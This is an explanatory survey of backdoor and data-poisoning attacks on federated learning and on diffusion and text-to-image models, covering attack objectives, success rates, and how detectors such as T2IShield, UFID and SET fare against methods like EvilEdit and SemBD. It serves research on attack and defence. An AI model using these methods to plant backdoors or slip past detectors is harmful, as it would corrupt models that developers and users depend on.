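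FLAME did far worse than in its developers' tests. Against the fixed patch, it missed 88% of the malicious changes, and only 4% of the changes it discarded were malicious. Dao and colleagues' attackers poisoned less than a third of each training batch, so their changes looked much like those of honest participants. When data are uneven, discarding many honest participants' changes can also lower the model's ordinary accuracy, according to *FedSurrogate* (2026), which proposes another defence.

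Scaled-up attacks were much easier to stop. When the malicious participants tried to replace the CIFAR-10 model in one round, they succeeded 99% of the time against plain averaging, 76% against Krum, 1% against a trimmed mean and 0% against clipping. The scaled changes were unlike the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum treated them as the consensus. An attacker can also submit a change designed to be selected by Krum. *Bypassing Krum* (2026) reports success rates of at least 98% with such an attack, whether the participants' data were mildly or very uneven.

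Some claims for attacks also look weaker under controlled conditions. Splitting a trigger among participants made the backdoor less effective in Dao and colleagues' tests, where the server chose participants at random. The original study had made all the attackers take part together. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) point out in *SoK* that the original study also compared four attackers who each had a piece of the trigger with one who had all of it. In 875 training runs, they varied the number of attackers and the splitting separately. Adding attackers raised the success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the set-up. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions were equally well tuned, and helped only when the pieces were far apart.

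Participants can also train a model without a central server by exchanging updates with their neighbours. *BackDFL* (2026) adapted 13 defences to this arrangement and found that most failed to stop backdoors from spreading, including some that had worked with a server.

### How many phones could an attacker control?

Most of these experiments give the attacker a share of participants that would be enormous in a real service. Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of federated system. One trains on between a thousand and ten billion devices and chooses a small fraction of them in each round. The other links at most a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, all of which take part in every round.

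For systems of devices, they estimate that an attacker could poison the data on at most about 0.1% of the devices. Submitting arbitrary changes requires breaking into each device, which they think is possible for at most 0.01%. These limits come from surveys and discussions with experts, not from measured attacks. Google's phone keyboard had about a billion installations, so 0.01% would be 100,000 phones. Buying that many at the paper's price of $25 each would cost $2.5 million, and the attacker would then have to keep them running undetected. Someone with that much access could make money more directly by stealing passwords.

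The paper's experiments test untargeted poisoning, which is meant to make the model worse for everyone, rather than backdoors. At the realistic shares, such attacks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point when the server used clipping, Multi-Krum or a trimmed mean. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that simple defences are enough against untargeted poisoning. They write in the appendix that backdoors are different, and that falsifying labels alone can plant one despite the best defences.

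The estimates of how many devices an attacker could control apply to backdoors too. In a system of 10 million phones, 0.01% is 1,000. If the server chooses 1,000 phones per round, it will pick a malicious one about every ten rounds. Without clipping, one may be enough to replace the model, so keeping the share of malicious phones small does not by itself protect the system. Plain averaging, which does not clip updates, was the only method Shejwalkar and colleagues found in real applications in 2021.

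With clipping, the attacker's average influence per round is proportional to the share of participants it controls. In the one-weight example, an attacker with 10% of the participants needs about five rounds to move the weight by 0.5. An attacker with 0.01% needs about 5,000 rounds, even if no honest participant's update moves the weight back. A rare trigger may need a smaller change, but the edge-case attacks that beat clipping still relied on 0.5% to 1% of participants.

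When only a handful of organisations take part, a single malicious one makes up a large share of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such an attack unlikely because these organisations sign contracts and maintain their software professionally. They did not test what would happen if an organisation did submit malicious changes.

### After the attacker leaves

Lian and colleagues measure a backdoor's persistence from the last round in which the server uses a malicious change. Of the 19 studies of coordinated attacks they reviewed, 12 don't measure persistence in this sense, because they report no period of purely honest training after the attack. *DOPA* (2025) reports that a single attacker kept its success rate near 100% through 2,000 rounds under two defences, but these are rounds of training rather than rounds after the attack.

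Dao and colleagues continued honest training for 300 rounds after each attack. On CIFAR-10, the fixed patch's success rate stayed above 50% for 263 rounds with plain averaging, 127 with clipping and 20 with a trimmed mean. The server's learning rate may explain part of this difference. In a separate test, a higher learning rate made the model both learn and forget the backdoor faster.

Some newer attacks last much longer in their developers' own tests. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), the attackers took part in the first 400 rounds, and the attack stayed effective for over 1,000 rounds despite the FLAME defence and uneven data. *SPA* (2025) reports a success rate above 90% for more than 900 rounds, but against a server with no defence.

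A backdoor may last longer if the attacker takes part only occasionally. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), a study of federated surveillance systems, backdoors took 53 rounds of honest training to settle below a 25% success rate after continuous attacks, and 250 rounds after occasional ones.

### Checking changes the server cannot see

Krum, trimmed means and FLAME all need to compare individual changes, which secure aggregation hides from the server. The server can still add noise to the combined model. Clipping is harder, because the server can't see the size of each change and a malicious participant won't shrink its own. Sun and colleagues suggest range proofs, which let participants prove that a hidden number is within a limit. In 2019, researchers were still working on making these proofs efficient enough.

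Cryptography can also let a server compare changes without reading them. Nguyen and colleagues designed a version of FLAME that does this with secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. *SAFELearning* (2021) instead assigns participants to random groups and reveals part of each group's combined change, so the server can look for unusual groups. In a simulation with 1,000 users, this made model replacement much less effective. Dao and colleagues assumed that the server could read every participant's change, so their results for Krum, trimmed means and FLAME apply only to services that allow this or can run the same checks on hidden data.

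## How can a text-to-image model be made to draw what the prompt did not ask for?

An attacker can retrain or edit one part of a published text-to-image model so that a trigger in the prompt changes the whole picture, one object in it, or its style. Retraining the text encoder takes less than two minutes, and the tampered model draws almost as well as the original when the trigger is absent. Detectors catch several of these attacks reliably, but do much worse against direct edits of the model's attention weights and against triggers that are a sentence's structure or meaning instead of a fixed word.

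### Where a backdoor can sit

Stable Diffusion, a family of text-to-image models that anyone can download, has three main parts. The text encoder, taken from CLIP in the early versions, turns each token of the prompt into an embedding. The denoising network, guided by these embeddings, removes noise from a compressed version of the image. The image decoder then turns the result into pixels.

The prompt enters the denoising network through cross-attention layers, which compute

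$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,\qquad K=W_K c,\quad V=W_V c$$

$c$ contains the prompt's embeddings, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The queries $Q$ come from the unfinished picture. The keys $K$ determine how strongly each region of the picture responds to each token, and the values $V$ determine what the token contributes there. An attacker can retrain the text encoder, retrain the denoising network, or edit only the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. None of the attacks below alters the image decoder, which never receives the prompt.

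### A mark in the starting noise

Early attacks targeted generators that take no prompt and turn noise into pictures like those in their training data. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) presented BadDiffusion, which makes such a generator produce one picture chosen by the attacker when the starting noise contains a trigger.

In ordinary training, a forward process turns each picture into noise over many small steps, and the network learns to reverse them. One forward step is:

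$$x_t=\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x_{t-1}+\sqrt{\beta_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $x_t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, $\epsilon$ is fresh random noise and $\beta_t$ sets how much of it the step adds. For poisoned examples, BadDiffusion starts from the attacker's target picture and adds a third term:

$$x_t=\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x_{t-1}+\big(1-\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\big)\,r+\sqrt{\beta_t}\;\epsilon$$

The new symbol $r$ stands for a training picture with the trigger stamped on it. If $\beta_t$ is 0.02, a step keeps 99% of the previous picture and mixes in 1% of $r$. After enough steps the target picture has disappeared, leaving only $r$ and noise. To reverse this process, the network must predict the noise plus a small multiple of $r$. Each denoising step then removes some noise and a little of the trigger, until the target picture appears.

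Chou and colleagues retrained a face generator released by Google so that noise marked with a pair of glasses produced a picture of a cat. This worked when they poisoned 20% of the training pictures. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 5% was enough for most combinations of trigger and target, and ten passes through the data were sometimes enough. These rates are not comparable with those for attacks that only poison the data, because here the attacker also changes the training loss.

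TrojDiff, by Chen, Song and Li (2023), marks the noise differently. Its starting point is a mixture of a trigger image $\delta$, such as a picture of Hello Kitty, and ordinary noise:

$$x_T=(1-\gamma)\,\delta+\gamma\,\epsilon$$

The weight $\gamma$ sets the share of noise. The attacker can make the generator produce a class of pictures from its original training data, a new class or a single picture. The success rate reached 96.9% for an existing class on a set of celebrity faces, and was always above 98% for a new class. TrojDiff's network predicts only the noise, so the denoising procedure has to subtract the trigger. The attacker therefore has to run a modified procedure as well as supply the marked noise, whereas BadDiffusion works with the ordinary procedure.

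Both attacks require someone to add a trigger to the starting noise, which software normally draws at random. The risk is greater when the generator starts from a picture supplied by someone else. BadDiffusion also produced its target when Chou and colleagues used the generator to restore damaged pictures that contained the trigger. They found by accident that limiting pixel values to their normal range at every denoising step disabled the backdoor with little loss of quality, though they expect a better attack could get around this defense.

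*VillanDiffusion* (2023), by the same researchers, extends the attack to other generators and to text prompts. Many users replace the original denoising procedure with a faster one with fewer steps. In tests with four such procedures, BadDiffusion's pictures were far from the target, with a mean squared error of about 0.13 for one target and 0.24 for another, while VillanDiffusion's error was below 0.001 for both. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this kind of attack in general using three weights that change over time, for the target, the trigger and the noise. VillanDiffusion calculates these weights from the generator's noise schedule.

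To backdoor Stable Diffusion, VillanDiffusion retrains the denoising network and leaves the text encoder unchanged. The trigger is a word or phrase in the prompt, such as "latte coffee", so the attacker does not need to alter the starting noise.

### Retraining the text encoder

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, tampered with the text encoder and left the denoising network unchanged. Their title refers to an internet prank in which a link unexpectedly leads to a Rick Astley music video. In their example, the model draws Rick Astley when a prompt asking for boats on a lake has one "o" replaced by the Cyrillic letter that looks the same.

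The attack starts with two copies of the clean encoder. The teacher $E$ stays fixed, while the attacker trains the student $\tilde E$ to minimize:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{w}\,d\big(E(w),\tilde E(w)\big)+\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{v}\,d\big(E(y_t),\tilde E(v\oplus t)\big)$$

The distance $d$ is the negative of cosine similarity. The first term keeps the student's embeddings of clean prompts $w$ close to the teacher's. The second pulls the student's embedding of any prompt $v$ containing the trigger $t$ toward the teacher's embedding of the attacker's target prompt $y_t$. The two terms correspond to the utility and effectiveness losses in BadEncoder, the attack on image encoders. The attacker needs only English captions, without pictures. Planting one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a single GPU.

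The target can also be an attribute. The target prompt is then the original prompt with the word containing the trigger replaced by a phrase such as "black and white photo", so only the style of the image changes. Struppek and colleagues planted up to 32 backdoors in one encoder, each with its own trigger character, and all of them worked. In some prompts, changing one letter left traces of what the user had asked for.

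They did not report a success rate because they considered success harder to define for pictures than for class labels. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, later measured a success rate of 97.6%. They also measured picture quality by FID, which compares the features of generated and real pictures, with lower scores meaning better quality. The FID was 24.8 with the backdoored encoder and 24.5 with the clean one.

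Few users would type a Cyrillic letter into an English prompt by accident. Struppek and colleagues suggest that an attacker could offer a tool that improves people's prompts and inserts the trigger, or publish prompts containing it for others to copy. Rejecting prompts with mixed alphabets would not stop every such attack, because the trigger can also be an emoji, an acronym or an ordinary word.

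Average quality scores can hide damage to clean prompts. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, planted a Rickrolling backdoor whose target was the black-and-white style. Afterwards the model sometimes drew colour pictures when a prompt without the trigger asked for "a black and white photo of a cat". The backdoor had moved the encoder's embeddings 9.4 times as far for 120 prompts about styles related to the target as for 120 neutral prompts. The ratio was 3.2 when the target was a blurry style, and only 1.5 when it was a dog. Researchers usually test with captions that seldom mention the target style, so the damage hardly affects the average.

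### Retraining or editing the denoising network

BadT2I, a 2023 attack by Zhai and others, retrains Stable Diffusion on pictures and captions that contain a trigger. Its pixel version adds a fixed patch to part of the picture, its object version replaces one thing with another, and its style version changes how the whole picture looks. The attacker controls the retraining, unlike someone who can only supply training pictures.

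An easier way to plant a backdoor is to use personalisation tools, which let users teach a generator a new subject, such as their own dog, from a few pictures. Textual inversion does this by learning an embedding for a new word, while DreamBooth retrains the model itself. The attacker pairs the trigger phrase with a few pictures of something the phrase does not describe. According to *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on diffusion models, this mismatch is the only change to the normal procedure.

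In EvilEdit, published in 2024, the attacker directly edits the cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ so that a trigger phrase produces roughly the same keys and values as the target. In one test, "beautiful dog" made the model draw a zebra. The method needs no pictures or training, and its developers say that the edit takes about one second.

Measured success rates for these attacks vary widely between studies. Chen and colleagues report 100% for EvilEdit, 75% for personalisation and 54% for BadT2I. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, report 47%, 93% and 100% respectively. The two studies used different triggers, targets and versions of the attacks.

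The length of the prompt also affects how well an attack works. In *PEPPER*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that most attacks worked nearly every time with short prompts such as "a photo of" followed by the trigger. With 100 longer captions written for real photographs, most became much less successful, and EvilEdit's success rate fell to zero. The other words in a longer prompt also shape the picture. The developers of EvilEdit and the textual-inversion attack had tested them only on short prompts, so their published success rates probably overstate the danger to people who write detailed ones.

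### Models with several text encoders

Most of this work uses versions 1.4 and 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, which have one text encoder. Stable Diffusion 3 combines the outputs of a smaller CLIP encoder, a larger CLIP encoder and a much larger language model, T5-XXL. An attacker who tampers with only one of the three has to overcome the correct embeddings from the other two.

Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Just Enough*, applied the Rickrolling attack to every combination of the three encoders. They looked for the smallest set that worked as well as altering all of them. They then repeated the attack on that set, training only adapters instead of the full encoders:

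| What the trigger changes | Encoders the attacker must alter | Success, full retraining | Success, adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | All three | 97.8% | 99% |
| One object | Larger CLIP encoder | 100% | 99% |
| The style | Both CLIP encoders | 99.6% | 100% |
| An action | Both CLIP encoders | 76% | 77% |

Altering both CLIP encoders but not T5-XXL replaced the whole picture only 70% of the time. Using more encoders therefore gives some protection against replacing the whole picture, but almost none against swapping an object or a style. The adapters had at most 0.2% as many parameters as the three encoders combined, and picture quality hardly changed.

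Chen and colleagues tested the whole-picture and style attacks on only 50 captions, and other AI models judged whether each attack had succeeded. They put the object trigger only in the word "dog" and the action trigger only in "pointing". Actions may be harder to control because they depend on how the denoising network arranges the objects, as well as on the text.

### Triggers defined by meaning

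A defender can search for a fixed trigger word by trying many words in turn. SemBD, an attack by Chen, Jiang and colleagues, avoids this by using a described situation as its trigger, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, however it is worded. The attack works because the text encoder gives similar embeddings to sentences with the same meaning.

Like EvilEdit, SemBD changes $W_K$ and $W_V$, but it does so by training them. The attacker writes 11 paraphrases of the trigger and trains the matrices to give each one the keys and values of the target prompt. A second loss keeps the original keys and values for fragments of the trigger sentence, so that a prompt about a cat alone does not activate the backdoor.

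In one test, 100 new paraphrases written by GPT-5 all set off the backdoor. Across five pairs of trigger and target, the average success rate was 99.9% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL, a larger version. The second loss reduced the share of incomplete prompts that set off the backdoor from 78% to 3% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 81% to 6% on SDXL.

In a separate test on SDXL, 38% of prompts that left out the subject still set off the backdoor, as did 30% of those that left out the scene. Unrelated prompts never did. Ordinary users could therefore set off such a backdoor unknowingly, which could spread the harm but also expose the attack.

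The backdoor's success rate stayed above 90% during further training on clean pictures. Removing 30% of the weights left the success rate at 97%. Removing half of the weights eliminated the backdoor but worsened image quality, raising the FID score from 23.8 to 47.5.

### Detecting triggered prompts

Most defences examine each prompt while the model is drawing. T2IShield, a method from 2024, compares the cross-attention maps, which show where each token affects the picture. Normally the map for "dog" differs from the map for "bench". Some triggers dominate the picture so much that the maps for all the tokens look alike, and T2IShield flags prompts where this happens. Its simple test measures how much the maps vary overall, and a finer one measures how they are correlated.

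UFID makes small changes to the prompt, generates several pictures and checks whether they are suspiciously similar. It needs no access to the model's internals. NaviT2I hides each token in the prompt in turn and measures how much the network's activity changes in the first denoising steps.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, proposed SET, which disturbs the attention layers deliberately. The defender multiplies the attention scores by a factor $\lambda$ before the softmax:

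$$R^{\lambda}=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\lambda\,\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

SET measures how far $R^{\lambda}$ moves from the normal output $R^{1}$ in several layers during the first five denoising steps. It learns the usual pattern from 1,000 clean prompts and flags any prompt that falls outside it. Li and colleagues prove that triggered and clean prompts are separable on average for $\lambda$ close to 1 if the two groups differ in their sensitivity to scaling. The proof assumes this difference instead of deriving it from how backdoors work. The scaling factors SET uses, between 0.2 and 20, are also far from 1, so the support for SET comes from experiments.

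They tested the detectors on five attacks. One of these, IBA, uses the grammatical structure of the sentence as its trigger. The table gives the share of prompts that each detector classified correctly, where guessing would score 50%:

| Detector | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | BadT2I | EvilEdit | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, finer test | 98.4% | 86.8% | 97.0% | 49.7% | 49.2% |
| UFID | 50.1% | 99.8% | 50.1% | 51.8% | 50.0% |
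| NaviT2I | 88.2% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 61.2% | 52.1% |
| SET | 97.9% | 96.9% | 99.3% | 65.1% | 64.9% |

UFID caught only VillanDiffusion, which makes almost the same picture every time. UFID relies on that similarity, so it misses backdoors that let the rest of the picture vary. T2IShield failed against EvilEdit and IBA, and SET was right only about two times in three. A better threshold could improve SET's accuracy, because it ranked a triggered prompt as more suspicious than a clean one 93% of the time for IBA and 83% for EvilEdit.

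Wang and colleagues look for irregularities over time instead. At each denoising step $t$, the network predicts the noise $\hat\epsilon_t$ in the picture. Their measure, temporal noise consistency, is the mean squared difference between neighbouring predictions:

$$\mathrm{TNC}_t=\mathrm{MSE}\big(\hat\epsilon_t,\hat\epsilon_{t-1}\big)$$

With a clean prompt, the model's noise predictions change smoothly from step to step. A trigger makes them change sharply at some steps. The detector learns a threshold for each step from 500 clean prompts. It classified 96% of prompts correctly for VillanDiffusion, 91% to 94% for two versions of BadT2I, and about 75% for EvilEdit and for a DreamBooth backdoor. An outside auditor could run this test on a company's model without seeing its parameters, but the company would have to provide the noise predictions.

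Studies disagree about how well the older detectors work. Li and colleagues report that T2IShield's finer test detects BadT2I with 97% accuracy, while Wang and colleagues report 51%, no better than guessing. Chen, Jiang and colleagues found that the same test caught only 7% of triggered prompts. The three groups may have tested different versions of BadT2I, which can change anything from a small patch to the style of the whole picture.

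SemBD evaded all the detectors its developers tried. NaviT2I, UFID and the two T2IShield tests caught between 2% and 26% of its triggered prompts, and they flagged between 5% and 19% of prompts on a model with no backdoor. T2IShield failed mainly because SemBD's target prompts ask for several objects, which spreads the model's attention over the picture. When the target was a single object, the two T2IShield tests caught 98% and 100% of triggered prompts, even though the trigger was still a meaning rather than a particular word.

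### Rewriting the prompt or repairing the model

PEPPER is designed to produce the right picture instead of rejecting the prompt. A language model rewrites every prompt in words that are distant in meaning but describe something that looks similar, and adds a few small details. For example, "latte coffee" becomes "beige beverage". Ordinary synonyms are not enough, because their embeddings are close to the trigger's. With one EvilEdit backdoor and short prompts, replacing words with synonyms left the attack's success rate at 100%, while PEPPER reduced it to 1%.

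On longer prompts, PEPPER reduced the success rate of Rickrolling and textual-inversion backdoors to zero. It was less reliable against VillanDiffusion, where success fell to 3% for one trigger and 17% for another but was still 81% for "latte coffee". UFID stopped that backdoor completely, so the two methods complement each other. Rewriting the prompt also changes the pictures the user gets, and FID was usually higher (worse) than with T2IShield. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that PEPPER leaves the backdoor in the model, and they did not test it on triggers defined by meaning.

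Removing the backdoor from the model is harder. One approach finds the trigger phrase and erases it with a concept-editing tool. Wang and colleagues tried this on an EvilEdit model that drew zebras for "beautiful dog". This cut the attack's success rate from 47% to under 1%, but FID on clean prompts worsened from 36 to 112. The edit had also damaged what the model had learned about the words in the trigger.

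Their own repair method doesn't require the defender to know which words are the trigger. A language model writes 100 longer versions of one prompt that the detector has flagged, and a separate, trusted image generator draws a picture of each. The defender then retrains the suspect model to make its output more like the trusted pictures and less like its own, but only at the denoising steps where the spikes occurred. On average over four backdoors, this cut the attack success rate from 85% to 1.5% and left FID on clean prompts almost unchanged. Retraining at all the steps for the same length of time only cut the success rate to 30%.

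A company that has a trusted generator may still prefer to repair its own model, to keep abilities it has added. But the repair can't begin until the detector has flagged a triggered prompt, and the detector is least accurate on EvilEdit and personalisation backdoors.

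## Can poisoned pictures alone backdoor a text-to-image model?

An attacker who only publishes captioned pictures can make a text-to-image model draw the wrong object for a chosen word, copy a protected picture or add a logo to its output. This attacker depends on a developer training on the pictures, whereas some other attackers alter the text encoder or the denoising network directly. Nearly all the evidence comes from finished models that researchers trained further on 100,000 pictures or fewer.

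### Few pictures for each word

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nightshade* that an attacker only has to outweigh the pictures of one concept, so a few hundred false pictures may do harm even though text-to-image models learn from hundreds of millions. They counted words in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, which has 600 million captioned pictures from the web. "Dog" appeared in 0.1% of the captions and "fantasy" in 0.04%. More than 92% of the nouns appeared in less than 0.04%, or 240,000 captions. They call this rarity "concept sparsity".

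They first tried simple mislabelling, such as pairing captions about dogs with pictures of cats. They trained a model from scratch on 1 million pairs, with an average of about 2,260 pictures related to each target concept. With 500 mislabelled pictures, the model failed to draw the concept 77% of the time according to a CLIP classifier and 82% of the time according to human raters. With 1,000, the figures were 92% and 98%. The 185 raters each judged how accurately the prompt described each of 20 pictures.

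### Dogs with the features of cats

The Nightshade attack needs fewer pictures and keeps the captions correct. The attacker takes a photograph $x$ of a dog and searches for a small alteration $\delta$ that gives it nearly the same features as a generated picture $x_a$ of a cat:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\big\|F(x+\delta)-F(x_a)\big\|^2\qquad\text{with }\delta\text{ too small for people to notice}$$

$F$ is the part of a text-to-image model that turns pictures into features. People still see a dog in a poisoned picture, but the model learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of a cat. The poisoned pictures all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary photographs of dogs vary so much that their effects partly cancel out.

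Shan and colleagues tested this on the model they trained from scratch and on three pretrained models, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd. They trained the pretrained models further on 100,000 new pairs (50,000 according to the appendix). The models failed to draw the chosen concept 70% to 80% of the time with 50 poisoned pictures and more than 84% of the time with 200. Clean models failed less than 8% of the time. When the attacker prepared 200 pictures using a different model from the victim's, the failure rate was still between 72% and 90%.

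These small numbers were enough because the poison only had to outweigh the new pictures in the update, not those used in earlier training. The three finished models had already learned each concept from about 986,000 related pictures on average. If 0.1% of the new captions mention dogs, 100,000 pairs contain about 100 dog pictures, and 100 poisoned pictures would make up half the dog pictures in the update.

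The damage spreads to related words, so a user can't avoid the poison by asking for a "puppy" instead of a "dog". After 200 poisoned pictures, SDXL failed 96% of the time on the target concept, 94% on the five or so concepts closest to it in the text encoder's embeddings, 79% on the next 13 and 36% on the next 52. More distant concepts were unaffected. Poisoning "fantasy art" also changed paintings in the style of Michael Whelan, a fantasy artist, but not those in the style of Van Gogh. After training on another 200,000 clean pairs, a Stable Diffusion 2 model poisoned with 500 pictures still failed 84% of the time.

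Shan and colleagues also poisoned 250 concepts at once, with 100 pictures for each. SDXL's images of everything got much worse, and its FID score rose from 15 to 39.6. However, this took 25,000 poisoned pictures, which would be a fifth of the training data even if the update also contained 100,000 clean pairs.

### Is an ordinary word a trigger?

Shan and colleagues distinguish Nightshade from backdoor attacks because it affects everyday prompts and needs no special trigger. Chen and Zhu classify it as a backdoor. They reproduced a simplified version with 100 mislabelled pet photographs and treated "dog" as the trigger.

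A trigger can be something that occurs in ordinary inputs, like the green cars in the federated experiments. A Nightshade attack on one concept leaves distant concepts alone, so it plants a backdoor, though one that has a very common trigger and also affects related concepts. Chen and Zhu found that the embeddings of prompts about cats, the attacker's target, had also moved, though less than those of prompts about dogs. The attack on 250 concepts is not a backdoor, since it damages the whole model. The single-concept backdoor is also easier to find than one with a secret trigger, because a developer can find it by asking for a dog but is unlikely to guess an odd character or phrase.

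The published success rates also don't show how well the attacker controls the output. Shan and colleagues counted as a success any picture that the classifier assigned to a different concept, whether or not it showed the attacker's target. Their tests with varied prompts, such as a dog in a rainforest, succeeded about 90% of the time, but the same cat picture every time would also have counted as a success. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model poisoned with Nightshade drew the same cat picture whatever the rest of the prompt asked for. With varied cat pictures as targets, the attack weakened or image quality dropped. The paper gives examples rather than success rates, and it describes Nightshade as using one fixed target, whereas the original generates a new target picture for each poisoned one.

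### Poison as protection for artists

Shan and colleagues built Nightshade for artists and companies that don't want AI developers to train on their pictures. These owners can add their work to opt-out lists or tell web crawlers to stay away, but developers can ignore both, and owners have no reliable way to check. If training on unauthorised pictures might damage a model, developers would have a reason to ask for permission and pay for licences. The researchers released Nightshade as a standalone app, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days.

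One objection is that a single artist can do little to a common concept. In the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the concept, averaging 2% of it. At that rate, poisoning a concept with 986,000 related pictures would take about 20,000 poisoned ones. Shan and colleagues suggest that owners coordinate, or poison narrow concepts of their own, as Disney might with "Cinderella". The damage would also affect everyone who uses the model, including people who had no part in collecting the pictures.

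Developers may also be able to clean the pictures. LightShed, a method that Foerster and others published in 2025, learns to reconstruct the alteration and subtracts it from the picture. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), it does this accurately for the alterations several protection tools make, including ones like Nightshade's. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) argues that ordinary image-editing models can defeat such protections.

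Shan and colleagues expected that developers might learn to detect Nightshade, but argued that it would still work as a "do-not-train" label because developers would throw the poisoned pictures away. This argument fails if developers can remove the poison and keep the picture.

### BadNets applied to a picture generator

Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, tested the effect of the original BadNets method on a diffusion model. They stamped a patch on pictures of various objects, captioned them all "A photo of a garbage truck" and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the result. Users of the model type only text, so they can't supply the patch. Instead, the caption acts as the trigger, and the patch appears in the output.

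With 10% of a ten-category training set poisoned, they asked the model for 1,000 garbage trucks:

| What the model drew | Share |
|---|---|
| Another object, with the patch | 54% |
| A garbage truck, with the patch | 19.4% |
| A garbage truck, without the patch | 26.1% |
| Another object, without the patch | 0.5% |

No real picture of a garbage truck in the training set had the patch, so the model had combined the two by itself. FID for other prompts hardly changed.

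In total, 73% of the generated pictures had the patch. Pan and colleagues call this "trigger amplification", because patched pictures make up a larger share of the output than of the training data. In a set with ten equally common categories, the poisoned pictures would make up about half of those captioned "garbage truck", so the share rose from about 50% to 73%. That is a smaller increase than the 10% poison rate suggests. Most of the patched outputs showed the right object at poison rates below about 5% and the wrong one at higher rates.

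Amplification can help a defender, who can look for the patch in the model's output instead of the training data. In one test, this raised the chance that a detector would rank a patched picture as more suspicious than a clean one from 87% to 99%. When few training pictures are poisoned, a developer could also protect an image classifier by training it on generated pictures instead of the originals. With 1% poisoned, the patch triggered the backdoor 87% of the time in a classifier trained on the originals, but less than 1% of the time in one trained on generated pictures. With 5% poisoned, the rate for the classifier trained on generated pictures was 56%.

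### Scattered pieces of a protected picture

In *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), the attacker owns a picture and wants a model to copy it, in order to sue the company that trained the model. The attack, SilentBadDiffusion, divides the picture into about five elements, such as a cartoon character's eyes or tail, and places each element in new scenes with accurate captions. The attacker never adds the original picture to the training data, and no single poisoned picture closely resembles it. After training, the model puts the elements back together when a prompt lists them all.

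Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and averaged their results over 20 target pictures. At a poison rate of 5%, between 9% and 17% of the outputs counted as copies, depending on the dataset. At 15%, the range was 37% to 55%. They then kept the number of poisoned pictures at 118 on average and added more clean ones:

| Clean pictures | Poison rate | Outputs counted as copies |
|---|---|---|
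| 5,000 | 2.34% | 25.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.19% | 15.7% |
| 30,000 | 0.40% | 4.6% |
| 60,000 | 0.20% | 1.1% |

A fixed number of poisoned pictures therefore became much less effective as the dataset grew, unlike the poisoned texts in the language-model experiments by Souly and colleagues. But even a 1% success rate may be enough for a lawsuit, because the attacker can generate hundreds of pictures and needs only one good copy.

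The success rates count an output as a copy if SSCD, a network that detects copied pictures, gives it a similarity above 0.5 to the original. Wang and colleagues report no human ratings of the outputs. On their Pokémon dataset, the most similar clean picture scored 0.49 on average, so a score just above 0.5 is weak evidence of copying there. A generated picture from Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI scored 0.47, so it would not count as a copy.

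The paper's title refers to a test of five versions of Stable Diffusion. At a poison rate of 10%, the attack's success rate rose from 9% with version 1.1 to 33% with version 1.4 on one dataset, and from 18% to 48% on the other. It then fell slightly with version 1.5. These are successive versions of one model, so the test doesn't show that better models in general are easier to attack.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, reran the attack with 500 to 600 clean pictures, and it succeeded less often on Pokémon pictures, 16% of the time instead of 37% when 15% of the data was poisoned. With only six poisoned pictures, the original attack failed completely, while their strongest variant succeeded 13% of the time.

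### A logo without a trigger

The Silent Branding Attack makes a model add a logo to pictures whose prompts never mention it. Jang and colleagues use an automatic editing tool to blend the logo into existing pictures, for instance onto a backpack, and leave the captions unchanged. The attacker then publishes the collection for others to train on. Because the captions don't mention the logo, the model learns it as a normal part of pictures.

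The attack was tested with eight invented logos on SDXL models fine-tuned on either 3,000 general pictures or 78 tarot cards. When every training picture had the logo, it appeared in 45% of the general pictures and 40% of the tarot cards that the models generated. When a quarter of the training pictures had it, the figures were 10.5% and 14%. The attack also worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on FLUX, a newer model.

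An attack that affects every prompt has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor. Jang and colleagues also tested versions with one, which either added the phrase "4K, high quality" to the poisoned captions or put the logo only on pictures of backpacks. The logo then appeared much more often on the general pictures:

| Poison rate | No trigger | "4K, high quality" | "backpack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | not tested | 6.5% | 8.5% |
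| 5% | not tested | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 65% | 78.5% |

Few clean pictures have the trigger in their captions, so few of them weaken the association. This is concept sparsity again.

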